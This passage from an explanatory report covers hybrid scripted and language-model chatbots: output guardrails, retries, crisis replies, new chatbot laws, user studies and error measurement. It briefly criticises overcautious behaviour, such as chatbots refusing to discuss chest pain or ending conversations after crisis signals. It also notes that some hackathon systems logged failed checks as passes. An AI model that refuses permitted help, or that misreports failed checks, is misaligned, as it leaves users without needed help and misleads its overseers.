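2. The language model uses these examples to label the new message.
3. If the developers wrote a flow for that label, the toolkit follows it. Otherwise, it shows the model the most similar flows, and the model proposes the next step.
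4. The toolkit sends the scripted line for that step or has the model write one.

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the result depends heavily on the similarity search in the first step. The search might match "I want my money back" to the refund examples but miss "This was a waste of forty euros." This kind of rail can therefore miss a reserved topic, just as an intent detector can.

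Nvidia's researchers acknowledged that programmable rails are imperfect and recommended using them alongside the model's own safety training. In their tests, adding moderation rails to ChatGPT gave better protection than its training alone. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so the size of that benefit is probably different now.

### What each output check catches

Suppose the customer says, "We'd like to come at ten. My mother uses a wheelchair." The model drafts, "I've booked you both in for ten. Entry is free for wheelchair users and their companions." The robot can't make bookings, and free entry requires a disability certificate.

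| Check | Likely verdict on this draft | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word list that includes "booked" | Rejects it | The same promise in other words, such as "You're all set for ten" |
| Safety classifier | Passes it | False statements in polite language |
| Second model as judge | Rejects it if the judge's instructions mention promises | Faults that the instructions don't mention |
| Test against the source | Rejects the claim about free entry | True statements that don't answer the question |
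| Read-back check | Rejects both sentences | Tone, and facts that it doesn't extract |

Word lists are quick but ignore context, as they do in intent detection. A list that bans "shoot" would reject a reply about wedding shoots in the garden. Some systems instead require a certain word. In one of Handschuh and colleagues' examples, a reply about a university application must contain the decision produced by the rules. If that decision is "admitted", a simple search will also accept "not admitted". Handschuh and colleagues recommend having the model also return the decision in a separate field, so that the program can check that it exactly matches the rules' decision.

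A safety classifier is a model trained to recognise harmful text. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on examples of attempts to provoke harmful replies. Its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", is a single token, so it takes little time to generate. Developers can also give it their own categories, but *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* warns that the verdict depends on how well the model understands them. A classifier for hate and violence is also not designed to catch a reply that falsely confirms a booking.

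A judge is a language model that receives the draft and a question about it, such as "Does this reply promise anything the program hasn't done?" Designers can write a new question for each fault they find, without collecting training data. The wording of the possible answers matters too. Handschuh and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a caller had answered a question, and chose the labels "answered" and "not answered" because "yes" could be confused with the caller's own yes.

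Source tests check whether a claim appears in the text the model received. In the strict version, the model must supply a quotation, which is then searched for word for word in the source. This catches invented quotations, but it can reject correct information when the model misquotes the source. In one of Handschuh and colleagues' experiments, an eight-billion-parameter model extracted facts from documents with 60% accuracy without a strict quotation rule and 45% with one. In a looser version, a second model decides whether a passage supports the claim. This version can accept a paraphrase, but it may also accept one that omits a detail such as the certificate.

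### Reading the reply back

In a read-back check, an independent reader, usually another language model, receives only the finished reply and lists the facts in it, such as decisions, amounts and dates. Rules then compare this list with the facts the system meant to convey. In the garden example, the reader would list a booking for ten and free entry without conditions. Both facts fail the check because the system has no record of a booking and, according to its database, free entry requires a certificate.

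The reader has to use a different model or prompt from the writer, or it may repeat the writer's misinterpretation. It also shouldn't receive the intended facts, since it could then read them into an ambiguous sentence.

Several teams used this method at the October 2026 hackathon that produced the civil-protection alerts described earlier. In one system, a second reader with 70 billion parameters cut the share of instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2% of 2,078, or from about 96 instructions to about 4. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's results file and did not rerun the test. They don't report how many correct instructions the reader rejected, so its false-alarm rate is unclear.

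Read-back works best when rules have already determined what the reply should say, as when a model rewords a scripted reply. For an unexpected question, the system may have no list of intended facts to check against, but it can still compare some kinds of claim with its records. For example, any booking mentioned in the reply should match one in the system, and any price should match the database.

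### False alarms and misses

Suppose 2% of drafts are bad, and a check catches 90% of those but also rejects 5% of good drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, it rejects 18 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones. The share of bad replies falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but almost three-quarters of the rejected drafts were good.

A better generator makes this ratio worse. If 0.2% of drafts are unacceptable, the same check rejects about 25 good drafts for every bad one. A team that replaces its model should therefore retest its output checks, just as it should reconsider its match threshold.

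Combining checks reduces misses if they look for different faults, but it also adds false alarms. If five independent checks each reject 2% of good drafts, together they reject about 9.6%. Handschuh and colleagues describe a strict way to combine verdicts called "Fail-Safe Union". Designers rank the possible verdicts from least to most cautious, and the program uses the most cautious one that any check returns. If a check fails to run, the program treats the failure as a cautious verdict.

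That last rule is easy to get wrong. At the hackathon, two systems recorded broken checks as if they had succeeded. One recorded "yes" when its judge was unreachable, and the other recorded "clean" when a reply arrived in the wrong format.

Fail-Safe Union suits cases where the cautious outcome does little harm, such as holding a payment for a day. Handschuh and colleagues advise against it where caution can be harmful, giving the example of withholding an emergency call. The same problem would arise if a chatbot refused to discuss chest pain because one check classified the subject as unsafe.

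Extra controls also make a system slower and more expensive when the task is easy. In a test on five clean documents, Handschuh and colleagues found that a model alone answered correctly in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents per case. Their hybrid was slower and cost 0.72 cents per case.

### Trying again

When a draft fails a check, the program needs to change the prompt before calling the model again, because a model set to choose its most probable words will usually give the same reply to the same prompt. Asking the model to check its own answer without outside information can make the answer worse, according to earlier research that Handschuh and colleagues cite.

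The second prompt should therefore include the faulty draft and explain how to fix it. Handschuh and colleagues measured the effect with models that wrote formal rules. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 cases when the error message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message named the fix. In a larger test, the better messages raised the number of repairs within two attempts from 8 to 14 out of 15. These were syntax errors, and a badly worded apology may be harder to repair. For the garden draft, though, "You can't make bookings, so tell the customer that" should work better than "Rejected".

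Handschuh and colleagues also stop retrying when the same problem occurs twice, even if attempts remain. Some failures aren't worth retrying even once. If the database contains nothing about wheelchair access, a second draft can only be another guess or an admission that the robot doesn't know, and the system can give that admission immediately from a script.

Each attempt adds to the wait. Let g be the time to write a draft, c the time to check it and f the share of drafts that fail. With one retry allowed, the average wait is

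(1 + f)(g + c),

and the longest is 2(g + c). Suppose writing takes one second and 6.7% of drafts fail, as in the example above. A classifier that takes 40 milliseconds, like the one for the German smartwatch, gives an average of 1.1 seconds and a maximum of 2.1. A language model that takes a second to judge the draft gives an average of 2.1 seconds and a maximum of 4. Running several checks at the same time limits c to the slowest of them.

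The program also can't display a reply word by word while the model writes it, as many chatbots do, because it must check the text first. A voice system can check and speak one sentence at a time, but it may have to withdraw something in the second sentence after the customer has heard the first.

### Refusing or calling a person

Early chatbots often changed the subject instead of trying another reply. In 2020, Facebook researchers added a safety classifier to BlenderBot that checked the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the bot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested a random topic. Changing the subject avoids repeating an insult and works tolerably in casual conversation, but it is a poor reply to someone who has just described an injury, and it doesn't help a customer with a billing problem.

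A scripted refusal in a practical system should tell the user what the system can't do and what to do next. For the garden, it might be "I can't make bookings here. Shall I call a colleague who can?" The script can vary with the reason for the failure, such as a missing fact or a failed connection.

A person who takes over a conversation needs the transcript, the dialogue state and the reason for the transfer, or the customer has to start again. Handschuh and colleagues' design sends a person the cases that the rules leave undecided, and they advise against using the model's own confidence to choose these cases. The program also passes on the model's assessment, but only as a note, and the person decides.

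### When a crisis message is the wrong reply

Many chatbots respond to signs of suicidal thoughts with a fixed message and a helpline number. Critics say this can feel dismissive, especially if the bot then refuses to continue the conversation. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used generative chatbots for their mental health, and some felt rejected by safety guardrails when they were most vulnerable. The study is too small to show how common this is, and it doesn't compare fixed messages with generated ones.

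Fixed replies also reach many people who don't need them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 475 real cases and almost 10,000 others, so about 21 of every 22 fixed replies would be unnecessary. To cut that share to half, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 harmless messages. Novelists, worried friends and people using figures of speech would probably receive many of the unnecessary replies.

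An unneeded helpline number irritates a user briefly, while a missed crisis may lead to a death. This common argument is a good reason to keep the detection threshold low, but it doesn't justify ending the conversation. If users learn that certain words make the bot stop talking to them, some may avoid those words, and the detector will then miss those users.

Designers can keep the benefit of a script without making it the whole reply. When the signs of danger are weak, the system can ask a scripted question about whether the person is safe before it shows a helpline number. When the signs are clear, the model can write a sentence acknowledging what the person described, and the script can supply the helpline and the next step. Chirpy Cardinal divided the work similarly for personal problems: people wrote the opening and the model finished it. The generated sentence needs strict checks,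 and if it fails, the system should send only the scripted part. Combining the two seems better than sending a scripted message alone, though it puts some unapproved text into the conversation at the riskiest moment.

### Crisis duties in law

Some laws now require part of this design. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing social relationship. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish its details. They must also make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a user could mistake it for a person.

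Since November 2025, New York State has required companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The law doesn't prescribe the exact words, so operators can add a warmer sentence to the referral or continue the conversation after it.

California's definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would exclude many hybrid systems. But companies can't assume that such laws apply only to products sold as companions. Brinsa (2026) argues in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the definition in a newer New York law, S9051B, can cover general-purpose assistants.

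### Access to a person

Rules on customer service deal more directly with refusals and transfers. On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed a rule for systems in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, according to Sundaram (2026) in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Companies would have to disclose that the system is automated and let customers choose to deal with a person. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for the third and later violations.

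According to the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, a company that offers no route to a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule, though it could try to rebut this. The route has to take a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and come with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is too long, the company can offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a callback with a stated timeframe. Old-fashioned phone menus also count as automated systems.

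The proposal would also make it a deceptive practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong answers. A hybrid system could do this through its model, which can give wrong answers, or through its script, which can repeat "I don't understand" until the customer gives up. A sensible precaution is to offer to connect the customer to a person after the second failed turn, whichever component wrote the replies.

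WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) still listed the rule as a proposal on 17 November, and the city is accepting comments into December. The city can already act against misleading chatbots under existing law. Its lawsuit against CarGurus, a car-shopping platform, includes a complaint about an AI chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

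California has gone further with a law, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses with more than $500 million in revenue. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), these businesses will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a callback. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes the 15 minutes as a target for a good-faith effort. It also lists a simple way to ask for help online, an estimate of the wait, and a choice between text, email and telephone. The dialogue state would therefore need to record when the customer asked and how they want to communicate.

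The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), which introduced the bill, argues that automated systems handle routine requests well but do poorly when a case needs judgement, and that delays can affect access to medication. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* criticised an earlier version with a five-minute limit. It argued that the law should focus on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine, because a fast transfer doesn't guarantee a solution.

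New York's proposal would require companies to collect some evidence on this. At least once a year, they would have to count the conversations resolved without a transfer, and those with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Many companies treat a conversation that never reaches an employee as a success, even if the customer gave up. Counting returning customers would reveal some of those failures, but not the ones where the customer never came back.

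## How users rate hybrid systems

A hybrid system takes more work to build than a plain prompt for a language model and brings risks that a script doesn't have, so designers want to know whether users prefer it to either one. Comparing the hybrid with a script alone and with a model alone shows what each part adds. Comparing two hybrids can show which is better, but not whether either is better than a script or a model alone.

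### What the measures capture

Most studies ask people to fill in a questionnaire after the conversation. At the 2023 Dialogue Robot Competition, customers answered nine questions on seven-point scales. These covered how satisfied they were with the dialogue, how natural it was, how much they liked and trusted the robot, and whether they would visit the travel agency again. Such ratings reflect everything about the encounter, including the robot's voice and speed. Users can also be surprisingly forgiving. A bug made Team Irisapu's robot take more than a minute to respond, yet *Team Irisapu Project Description for DRC2023* reports that the robot's 15 customers gave it 3.93 for satisfaction, almost as much as the organisers' working baseline system received. They gave it only 2.67 for naturalness.

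Other studies ask people to choose between two versions. This can reveal a difference too small to show up in separate ratings, but not its size or cause. Choices are also unreliable when people only read the conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and judged which one would satisfy the user more, or whether they were about the same. They agreed 47.4% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. People who took part in both conversations may have firmer preferences.

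Conversation length is easy to measure from logs but hard to interpret, because people talk for longer both when they are interested and when the system keeps misunderstanding them. Answer length can also mislead. In the robotics-camp study by Sharma and colleagues, children's answers averaged 2.59 words before a generated follow-up question and 3.55 words after it, but the increase alone doesn't show greater interest, because a longer answer can also express annoyance.

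Task completion measures whether users got what they came for. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a trial in which participants reported whether the system had found what they wanted, given all the information they needed and, for a booking, supplied a reference number. They then rated their feelings separately on a five-point scale. The separation matters because a pleasant conversation can end without a booking. Users can also be wrong about whether they succeeded, so it is better to check booking records where they exist.

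### Lilobot with and without a language model

Lilobot, the simulated bullied child, provides one of the more direct comparisons between a hybrid system and a scripted one. Al Owayyed and colleagues first had four people rate 24 replies without knowing where they came from. Eight replies came from the script and 16 from a language model. Half of the model's replies responded to messages that matched no intent. The raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 on whether it was coherent, made sense and answered the counsellor's message. The model's replies averaged 6.30 and the scripted ones 6.28.

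Agreement between the raters was low, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. The scores therefore can't separate good replies from very good ones. The average of 6.30 combines both kinds of generated reply, so it doesn't show how well the model handled unexpected messages.

In the second study, 37 people each spent 15 minutes counselling the rules-only child and 15 minutes counselling the version with a language model. The order was random, and each conversation used a different bullying scenario. Twenty-six of the 37 preferred the version with the model. Participants also rated both versions on scales from −3 to 3.

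| Measure | With a language model | Rules only | Probability that the model version is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 98.8% |
| Humanlike behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 97.5% |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 90.5% |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 84.5% |

The evidence that the model version was more engaging is weak, since both versions scored about 2 out of 3. This may be because trying to help a bullied child is absorbing even when the replies are clumsy. Participants' comments suggest why they preferred the model version. Four mentioned the depth of the conversation with it, while none said this of the scripted version. Seven complained that the scripted version's replies were unnatural, compared with four for the model version. Ten complained that the scripted version was slow, compared with six for the model version, although the team had matched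 the delays. A wait may feel longer when the reply ignores what the person said, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

These results support using a language model in Lilobot, but they don't show that the fallback was responsible. Besides writing new replies to unmatched messages, the model version matched messages to intents differently and reworded the expected replies. If most messages matched an intent, participants may have been responding mainly to the reworded replies. Al Owayyed and colleagues suggest testing the components separately.

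The participants were also university graduates recruited online, not helpline volunteers. They could judge whether the child seemed real to them, but the study didn't measure whether practising with it made anyone a better counsellor.

### A randomised trial of Woebot

Woebot is a mental-health chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) report a late-2023 trial that randomly assigned 81 adults to a version with generated text and 79 to a rules-only version. Both versions offered the same limited set of features for two weeks. The generative version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, for nearly all its participants.

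| Result | With generated text | Rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Problems that Woebot reflected accurately, according to users | 98% | 69% |

The generative version identified users' problems much more accurately, yet users were no more satisfied with it. One explanation is that users could correct the rules-based version well enough by telling it when it had described a problem wrongly and trying again. These corrections might also explain some of the extra exchanges in the rules-based group, which a company that only counted messages could mistake for greater engagement.

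Participants don't seem to have noticed which version they had. When they had to choose between the two, about two-thirds of each group thought they were talking to the generative version, so 66% of the generative group were correct, compared with only 34% of the rules-based group. Designers may therefore overestimate how obvious a script is to users, at least in an app where the exercises follow a fixed pattern.

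The trial was too small to establish that the versions were equally satisfying. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true difference could plausibly range from about 2.5 points in favour of the rule-based version to 1.5 points in favour of the generative one. Campellone and colleagues all worked for Woebot's developer, and they present the results as exploratory.

The trial also provides little evidence about generated replies to unexpected inputs, because the generative version steered users back to the exercise when they wrote something off topic instead of answering them. The model mainly gave more specific replies at points where the designers already expected user input.

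### Adding reflections to MIBot

MIBot is a chatbot from the University of Toronto for smokers who are undecided about quitting. It uses motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks open questions and then reflects the person's answers back to them. In *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections for Increasing Readiness to Quit*, Brown, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested four versions on 349 smokers. All four asked the same kind of scripted questions, such as what the person liked most about smoking. The simplest version replied "Thank you" to each answer. The others used GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, to generate a reflection.

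The main measure was people's confidence that they could quit, rated from 0 to 10 before the conversation and again a week later.

| Version | Smokers | Average rise in confidence | Share whose confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions only | 52 | 1.0 | 60% |
| With generated reflections | 98 | 1.2 | 53% |
| With better reflections | 99 | 1.3 | 51% |
| With better reflections and a longer conversation | 100 | 1.3 | 61% |

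Users gained most of the benefit without the language model. The largest average rise in confidence was only 0.3 points above the rise with questions alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. About the same share of people became more confident with the simplest version as with the most elaborate one. The number of people who tried to quit did not change significantly in any version that Brown and colleagues could compare before and after.

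Participants rated the chatbot's empathy on the CARE scale, a questionnaire patients use to rate doctors and nurses. The two versions with better reflections scored significantly higher than the version without any. Designers who want people to feel understood therefore have some reason to add generated reflections, but the evidence that reflections help people quit is much weaker.

Brown and colleagues recruited a new group for each version between July and November 2022 rather than assigning people to versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The longest version also asked more questions, so it is hard to tell whether the reflections caused its results. As with Woebot, the model mostly responded to answers to scripted questions.

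### Hybrid systems against a model alone

The Toronto group later removed the scripted questions and let GPT-4o write the whole conversation. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, tested this version on 106 people and compared it with the last hybrid.

| Result | Hybrid, GPT-2 XL | Fully generative, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
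| Empathy, from 0 to 50 | 36 | 42 |
| Users who gave full marks for empathy | 3% | 11% |
| Rise in confidence after a week | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Ali and colleagues argue that scripting with limited generation restricts the natural flow of a conversation. Their newer chatbot dropped the script but also replaced GPT-2 XL with a far more capable model, so comparing the two versions can't separate the effects of these changes. They also caution that the confidence results are not directly comparable, because they recruited the groups at different times and the newer group started out less confident.

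The fully generative chatbot also had support. Clinicians helped refine its prompt over many rounds, and separate copies of GPT-4o checked its replies and determined when to end the conversation. Ali and colleagues expect to need more control over what it generates. Even so, it shows that a chatbot without scripted questions can earn good ratings in a field where expert scripts were once standard: 92% of its users enjoyed the experience, though only 66% found it helpful.

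Sun and colleagues' study of physical-activity chatbots allows a fairer comparison, because the same people tried every version and the hybrid used the same model, GPT-4o, as the version without a script. Participants rated the hybrid, which had the script in its prompts, higher for following motivational interviewing than either the script alone or GPT-4o alone. They often found the script-only chatbot rigid and less engaging.

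This is good evidence that the expert content helped, but weaker evidence that a system needs rules to control the conversation. When used alone, GPT-4o received only a topic, not the experts' questions. A detailed prompt might have supplied much of the same knowledge without a script, as the clinicians' prompt did for the smokers. To separate the effects of the content and the rules, a study would have to give both versions the same expert material and use rules to choose the next step in only one.

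### The 2023 Dialogue Robot Competition

The competition at the two Japanese travel agencies produced the most ratings of hybrid robots talking to members of the public. Twelve teams took part in the preliminary round, and the organisers added a baseline system that used GPT-4. In all, 419 customers talked with a system and filled in the questionnaire. Minato and colleagues report the scores for all the systems but name only the four finalists. The Osaka University robot competed as Team ROS.

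| System | Customers | Satisfaction with dialogue | Overall impression | Made a plan they thought feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIYAMA | 17 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 94% |
| ROS (Osaka) | 20 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 85% |
| JERRY_cis | 14 | 4.07 | 4.48 | 86% |
| SB Intuitions | 27 | 4.30 | 4.41 | 85% |
| GPT-4 baseline | 200 | 4.04 | 4.30 | 77% |

The overall impression score is the average rating across all nine questions. The Osaka robot beat the baseline by 1.16 points on satisfaction and 0.85 on overall impression, even though it used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. Yanagimoto and colleagues state that combining rules with a language model improved satisfaction, but they report no test of their robot without the combination.

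Minato and colleagues don't report how much individual scores varied. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which is common on a seven-point scale, the average from 20 customers has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. In that case, the Osaka robot's lead over the baseline probably isn't due to chance, but the 0.51-point gap between it and MIYAMA could be.

Even a real lead wouldn't prove that the hybrid design caused it, because every team used a language model and the competition included no purely scripted robot for comparison. The Osaka robot also had its yes/no classifier, its mood estimator and a route-planning service, all of which the baseline lacked. The baseline asked GPT-4 to write a database search, choose sights from the results and then compose a reply, with prompts that described how the conversation should go.

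Running these steps one after another takes time, whereas a scripted line is ready immediately. Minato and colleagues found that waiting significantly affected users' impressions, so the Osaka robot may have benefited as much from speed as from better replies. Speed would still be an advantage of scripts, but a smaller one as models get faster.

Features other than how a system produces its replies can strongly affect its ratings. MIYAMA's successful robot used a camera to observe customers and complimented them on their appearance, which Minato and colleagues think contributed greatly to its scores. Such compliments could raise a robot's ratings whether its replies were scripted, generated by a model or a mix of both.

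The other hybrids in the competition did not all do well, which shows that systems fitting the same description can receive quite different ratings. Much like the Osaka team, Team NTT-EASE wrote its dialogue flow by hand, used a language model to answer customers' questions and analysed the sentiment of their replies. It missed the final and, like every other team that did, scored lower than the Osaka robot for satisfaction. The robot described in *Enhancing Consistency in Multimodal Dialogue System Using LLM with Dialogue Scenario* (Onozeki, Qi and colleagues, 2023) also followed a written scenario, and it came fifth for impressions.

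### What happened in the final

The final took place at a science museum in Tokyo in December 2023, according to Doshisha University's *DRC2023で優秀賞を受賞*. Dialogue researchers and people from the tourism industry now judged the robots instead of ordinary customers. Each of the four finalists had one conversation, and the best two went on to a deciding round. *ロボット対話によるインタラクティブ観光プランニング* (Sato, Ohagi and colleagues, 2024) gives the total scores from the five judges.

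| Team | Rank among finalists with customers, by impression | First stage | Deciding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB Intuitions | 4 | 82 | 107 |
| ROS (Osaka) | 2 | 80 | 76 |
| JERRY_cis | 3 | 80 | Did not take part |
| MIYAMA | 1 | 75 | Did not take part |

The judges reversed the top and bottom of the preliminary ranking. MIYAMA, the customers' favourite, came last, and SB Intuitions rose from fourth to first. Customers and experts may value different things, but each robot had only one conversation in the first stage. SB Intuitions beat the Osaka robot by 2 points in that stage and by 31 in the deciding round, so a single conversation is an unreliable basis for ranking designs.

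The winning system, from SB Intuitions, relied on its language model more than the Osaka robot did. The team had used rules to control the scenario in 2022, but decided that this would be too difficult for the longer 2023 task. Its 2023 robot divided the conversation into five broad phases and used GPT-4 to write nearly everything within them. The program moved to the next phase when the model signalled that the current one had achieved its purpose, or after a maximum number of turns. The team believes it won because it made the best use of generation and built a system that rarely broke down.

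The robot still had trouble moving through its script. In several preliminary conversations it stayed in the phase for choosing sights and never settled on two. The speech recogniser also misheard temple names, which led the robot to mix up sights or offer tours that didn't exist. The robot's victory suggests that giving the model more freedom helps, but it doesn't show that a robot without any phases would have done better.

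### High ratings without a relevant comparison

Some hybrid systems, such as the simulated cancer patient SOPHIE, have good user results that don't bear on the choice between scripts and models. Haut and colleagues randomly assigned 51 healthcare students and professionals either to practise with SOPHIE or to read about the same communication skills. Before and afterwards, everyone talked to an actor playing a patient, and the actor and four other raters scored each conversation.

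The SOPHIE group's overall score rose by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reading group's rose by 0.06. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a satisfaction score, because most of the raters didn't know which training a participant had received or whether a conversation took place before or after it. But only the SOPHIE group received detailed feedback on its own conversations, so a fully scripted patient with the same feedback might have taught people just as much.

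The participants' ratings also suggest that a training system can be useful without being very convincing. They rated the feedback 4.68 out of 5 and usability 4.22, but the realism of the virtual patient only 3.40. Some found the patient's expressions and abrupt speech uncanny, and others noticed robotic phrases such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions."

Sharma and colleagues tested their reflection system without a comparison group, but their close reading of the conversations helps explain why users liked or disliked it. The model wrote a total of 24 follow-up questions for nine children, and nine of the questions led to a fuller answer. Of the 15 that didn't, 11 didn't fit the child's mood and four got the subject wrong, like the question about the robot's hair described earlier.

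Some children enjoyed the attention, and one liked that the robot seemed happy about everything they had accomplished. Others felt that the robot kept asking the same thing in different words, and one estimated that it had asked "like 27" questions. Two of the nine children never received a generated question, so their opinions were about the script. An average rating would have hidden both this and the split in opinion.

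### How to isolate the fallback

None of these studies changes only the response to unexpected inputs. A study that did so could use the travel robot and proceed as follows:

1. The team builds one robot with a fixed script, detector, voice and database.
2. Customers talk to it as usual until the detector first flags an unexpected input.
3. At that moment, the program randomly assigns the customer to one of two groups for the rest of the conversation. One group gets generated replies to unexpected inputs, and the other gets the best scripted fallback the team can write.
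4. In both groups, the robot then returns to the script in the same way and waits equally long before replying.
5. Afterwards, customers rate the conversation and say whether the robot answered their question. The team checks from the logs whether they completed a plan.

If the scripted fallback is only "Okay" before the system moves on, almost any generated reply will look good by comparison. A fairer test would use a helpful scripted refusal that offers to call a colleague.

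Assigning customers when they first leave the script makes the study more efficient, because the two robots behave identically until then. Suppose a conversation has 15 customer utterances and 6% of inputs are unexpected, as in the Alquist conversations. If these inputs occur independently, about 60% of conversations contain at least one. The other 40% never reach the fallback, so including them would dilute its measured effect.

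For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 16σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference the team wants to detect. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, that means 144 people per group. To find 288 customers who leave the script, the team would need about 480 conversations. If it assigned everyone at the start and compared all the ratings, it would need almost 800. With 20 people per group, about as many as talked to each competing robot in 2023, the team could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 points.

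The team could add a third group to compare the hybrid with a model alone. In this group, the same model would write every reply, using the same facts and expert advice. These conversations would differ from the first line, so the program would have to assign customers to this group, and to a new hybrid group for comparison, before the conversations began. The team could also repeat the study without matching the delays, to find out whether customers would still prefer generated replies at their natural speed.

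Studies should recruit participants who have questions of their own. Sato and colleagues noticed that many customers in the competition didn't really want to visit Kyoto, and one said that anywhere with nice scenery would do. People with little at stake may be satisfied with any friendly answer. Someone planning a real trip with a mother who uses a wheelchair cares whether the path is level, but might still rate a confident guess higher than an honest "I don't know." Researchers would need to ask that person again after the visit, or check the robot's answer against the facts.

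## Measuring wrong and inappropriate replies

Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to rare harm, because most conversations contain none. Suppose a hybrid system generates 6% of its replies, and 2% of those are bad. The chance that a given system turn is a bad generated reply is 0.06 × 0.02, or 0.12%. If turns are independent, the chance that a conversation with 20 system turns contains at least one is

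1 − (1 − 0.0012)²⁰ ≈ 2.4%.

A service with 100,000 conversations a month would have about 2,400 with a bad generated reply. Even if each one lowered the user's rating by three points on a seven-point scale, the average would drop by only 0.07 points. A team would need about 7,000 conversations per version to detect this drop, based on the sample-size formula in the previous section and the same spread of ratings. In practice the drop would be smaller, since some users would rate a false reply highly because it sounded helpful.

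Turns in a conversation are rarely independent. A user who asks one unexpected question will often ask another on the same subject, and the model may get both wrong. The same number of bad replies would then affect fewer conversations, but more seriously, than if errors were independent, so a team should count both bad replies and affected conversations.

### Separate counts for scripts and models

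Reviewers need at least two labels for bad replies. A false reply states something untrue. An inappropriate reply is offensive, harmful, outside the system's role or unsafe for the particular user, even if it is true. The log also has to record whether a person or a model wrote each reply. These invented examples show how the travel robot could produce all four combinations of label and author.

| Who wrote the reply | False | Inappropriate |
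|---|---|---|
| People, in advance | Gives last year's admission price | Says that delicious food makes us happy, to someone who has just mentioned an eating disorder |
| Model, during the conversation | Guesses that the garden path is level | Offers the same person tips for losing weight |

Suppose a system gives 94,000 scripted replies and 6,000 generated ones. If 0.3% of the scripted replies and 2% of the generated ones are bad, that makes 282 bad scripted replies and 120 bad generated ones. The combined error rate is 0.4%. The team couldn't tell from that figure alone that a generated reply is almost seven times as likely to be bad as a scripted one, or that most of the bad replies are scripted. It might spend months improving the model when the intent detector causes more of the bad replies.

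The combined rate also depends on users' behaviour. If they left the script twice as often, the rate would rise to 0.5% even though neither the scripts nor the model had become less reliable. Replies that a model has reworded, or that a script begins and a model finishes, need a separate category.

### How many replies to label

A random sample of 300 replies from this system would include only about 18 generated ones, so the team should sample scripted and generated replies separately. If it labels 300 generated replies and finds six bad ones, its best estimate of the rate of bad generated replies is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

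If reviewers find no bad replies in a sample of 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is r, the chance that 300 independent replies are all acceptable is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1%. For a sample of n replies with no bad ones, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so reviewers would need about 3,000 replies without a bad one to show that the rate is below 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, the service with 100,000 conversations a month would have almost 1,200 conversations with a bad generated reply.

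Measured error rates can depend heavily on the test set, as an example from the October 2026 hackathon shows. Handschuh and colleagues report that one team tested an invoice-paying agent on 300 invoices it should have refused. A language model alone paid 178, and code checks alone let through 89. When either the model or the code could block a payment, the agent paid none (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.3%). In an earlier blind test, before the team added some of its checks, the combination paid 29 of 600, or 4.8%. The later checks may have removed those errors, but only another blind test could confirm this.

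The 3/n rule also assumes independent replies. If reviewers take m replies from each conversation, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation, n replies are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

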